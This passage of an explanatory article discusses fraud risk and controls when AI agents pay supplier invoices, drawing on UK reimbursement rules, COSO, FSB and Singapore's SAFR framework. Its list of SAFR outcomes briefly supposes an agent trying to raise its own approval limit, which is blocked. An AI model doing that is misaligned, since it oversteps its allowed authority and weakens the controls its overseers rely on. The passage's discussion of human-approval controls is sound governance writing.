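Victims in the UK have much better protection if they are individuals, charities or microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten employees and low turnover. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the bank of a victim who was tricked into making a transfer must normally repay the loss within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half of the repayment. The banks can refuse if the victim took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, although the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. The rules don't cover international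 payments.

Banks now reimburse 97% of the money claimed in cases these rules cover, and 65% across all claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The rules would give nothing to a company the size of the carton buyer. That seems unlikely to change soon, because the regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a consultation for December 2026 and decisions for May 2027, and doesn't list cover for larger businesses among the topics.

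Even a microenterprise is less certain of protection when an agent makes the payment. The rules protect customers who are deceived into authorizing a payment. Under the regulator's guidance, a payment made by an accountant or lawyer may be covered if the customer personally authorized it. By that logic, a shop owner whose agent paid a false invoice on its own might not qualify. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that banks could face large losses if regulators took a similar approach to payments by agents. It suggests that financial firms agree in their contracts with agent developers how to share the risk. A company that buys payables software should likewise find out which losses its vendor will cover before turning on automatic payments.

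### Duties of internal control

U.S. law also requires public companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that management has authorized their payments. The SEC's 2018 report on the nine defrauded companies was about this requirement. The SEC did not charge those companies, but it warned others to consider such fraud when designing their controls.

The usual guide to these controls comes from COSO, a group of US accounting and finance organizations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies its existing framework of 17 principles to generative AI. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, companies should list their uses of AI and match the amount of review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each. The accounting firm EisnerAmper's *COSO Released GenAI Governance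 Guidance* (2026) draws from the guidance the rule that a model's output should be treated as an assertion that someone has to validate. In the carton invoice example, the assertion that the supplier had changed banks came from the criminal, and the model only repeated it.

### What financial regulators recommend for agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft suggested requiring approval by a person or by two parties above a certain amount for agents that make financial transactions, restricting their access to payment systems, and recording every transaction. These controls closely resemble the conditions for the two highest levels of authority in accounts payable.

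In October, the FSB's final guidance dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison makes some sense, since an employee has a login, a defined job and a manager, but the final guidance tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may pursue their goals in unexpected ways, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance also recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

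Dropping the comparison between agents and employees was probably right for payments. A company can give a new clerk a $10,000 approval limit partly because the clerk could be fired for misusing it, but an agent has no job to lose.

Singapore has the most concrete proposal. In July 2026, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a framework called SAFR for checking each action an agent proposes before it happens. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists four possible outcomes. In a payables department, they might work like this:

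- The action goes ahead, such as a small payment to an unchanged account.
- It goes ahead with a flag for later review, such as a payment close to the supplier's monthly limit.
- It waits for a person, such as the carton invoice.
- The system refuses it, such as an attempt by the agent to raise its own limit.

None of this is binding. The FSB's guidance isn't an international standard, and SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). But the Monetary Authority has said that agents will fall under the broader AI guidelines it is finalizing. These documents are written for financial firms, so the food company could ignore them without breaking any rule, though its bank may not be able to.

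### Do limits cancel the savings?

Every limit on what an agent may approve sends some invoices back to a person, and companies buy agents to avoid that work. This is the strongest practical objection to limits. The usual reply is that most invoices are routine and small, so a limit can preserve most of the savings.

The loss formula can test this. Suppose that 16,000 of the 20,000 monthly invoices are for $2,000 or less, another 3,000 are for up to $10,000, and the other 1,000 are for up to $50,000. Each manual review takes five minutes, at $40 an hour. These numbers are also invented. The loss estimates use the earlier values and assume that criminals always bill the maximum and that the limits per payee stop them from doing so again.

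| Limit for automatic payment | Invoices a person reviews | Cost of review | Expected fraud loss | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic payment | 20,000 | $66,667 | $0 | $66,667 |
| $2,000 | 4,000 | $13,333 | $400 | $13,733 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $3,333 | $2,000 | $5,333 |
| $50,000 | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In this example, the $2,000 limit keeps 80% of the saving in staff time, and the $10,000 limit is cheapest overall. Removing the last reviews saves $3,333 but adds $8,000 in expected fraud. The table leaves out frauds that get past the reviewers, which would make the stricter limits look a little worse. It also leaves out the harm a single $50,000 loss could do to a small company, which would make the stricter limits look better.

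US government agencies made a similar tradeoff when they began checking only a sample of small invoices. However, ordinary software can already pay small matched invoices, so a company should count only the extra savings an agent brings. Many of those savings come from the unusual invoices that a limit sends to a person.

The reply also doesn't work for a builder or manufacturer that receives a few hundred large invoices a month, because such a company can set limits by supplier instead of one low limit for everyone. The packaging supplier's usual $48,200 invoice isn't especially risky if it matches the order and the money goes to an account that has been on file for years. The company could let its agent pay it automatically and still send the one with a new account number to a clerk.
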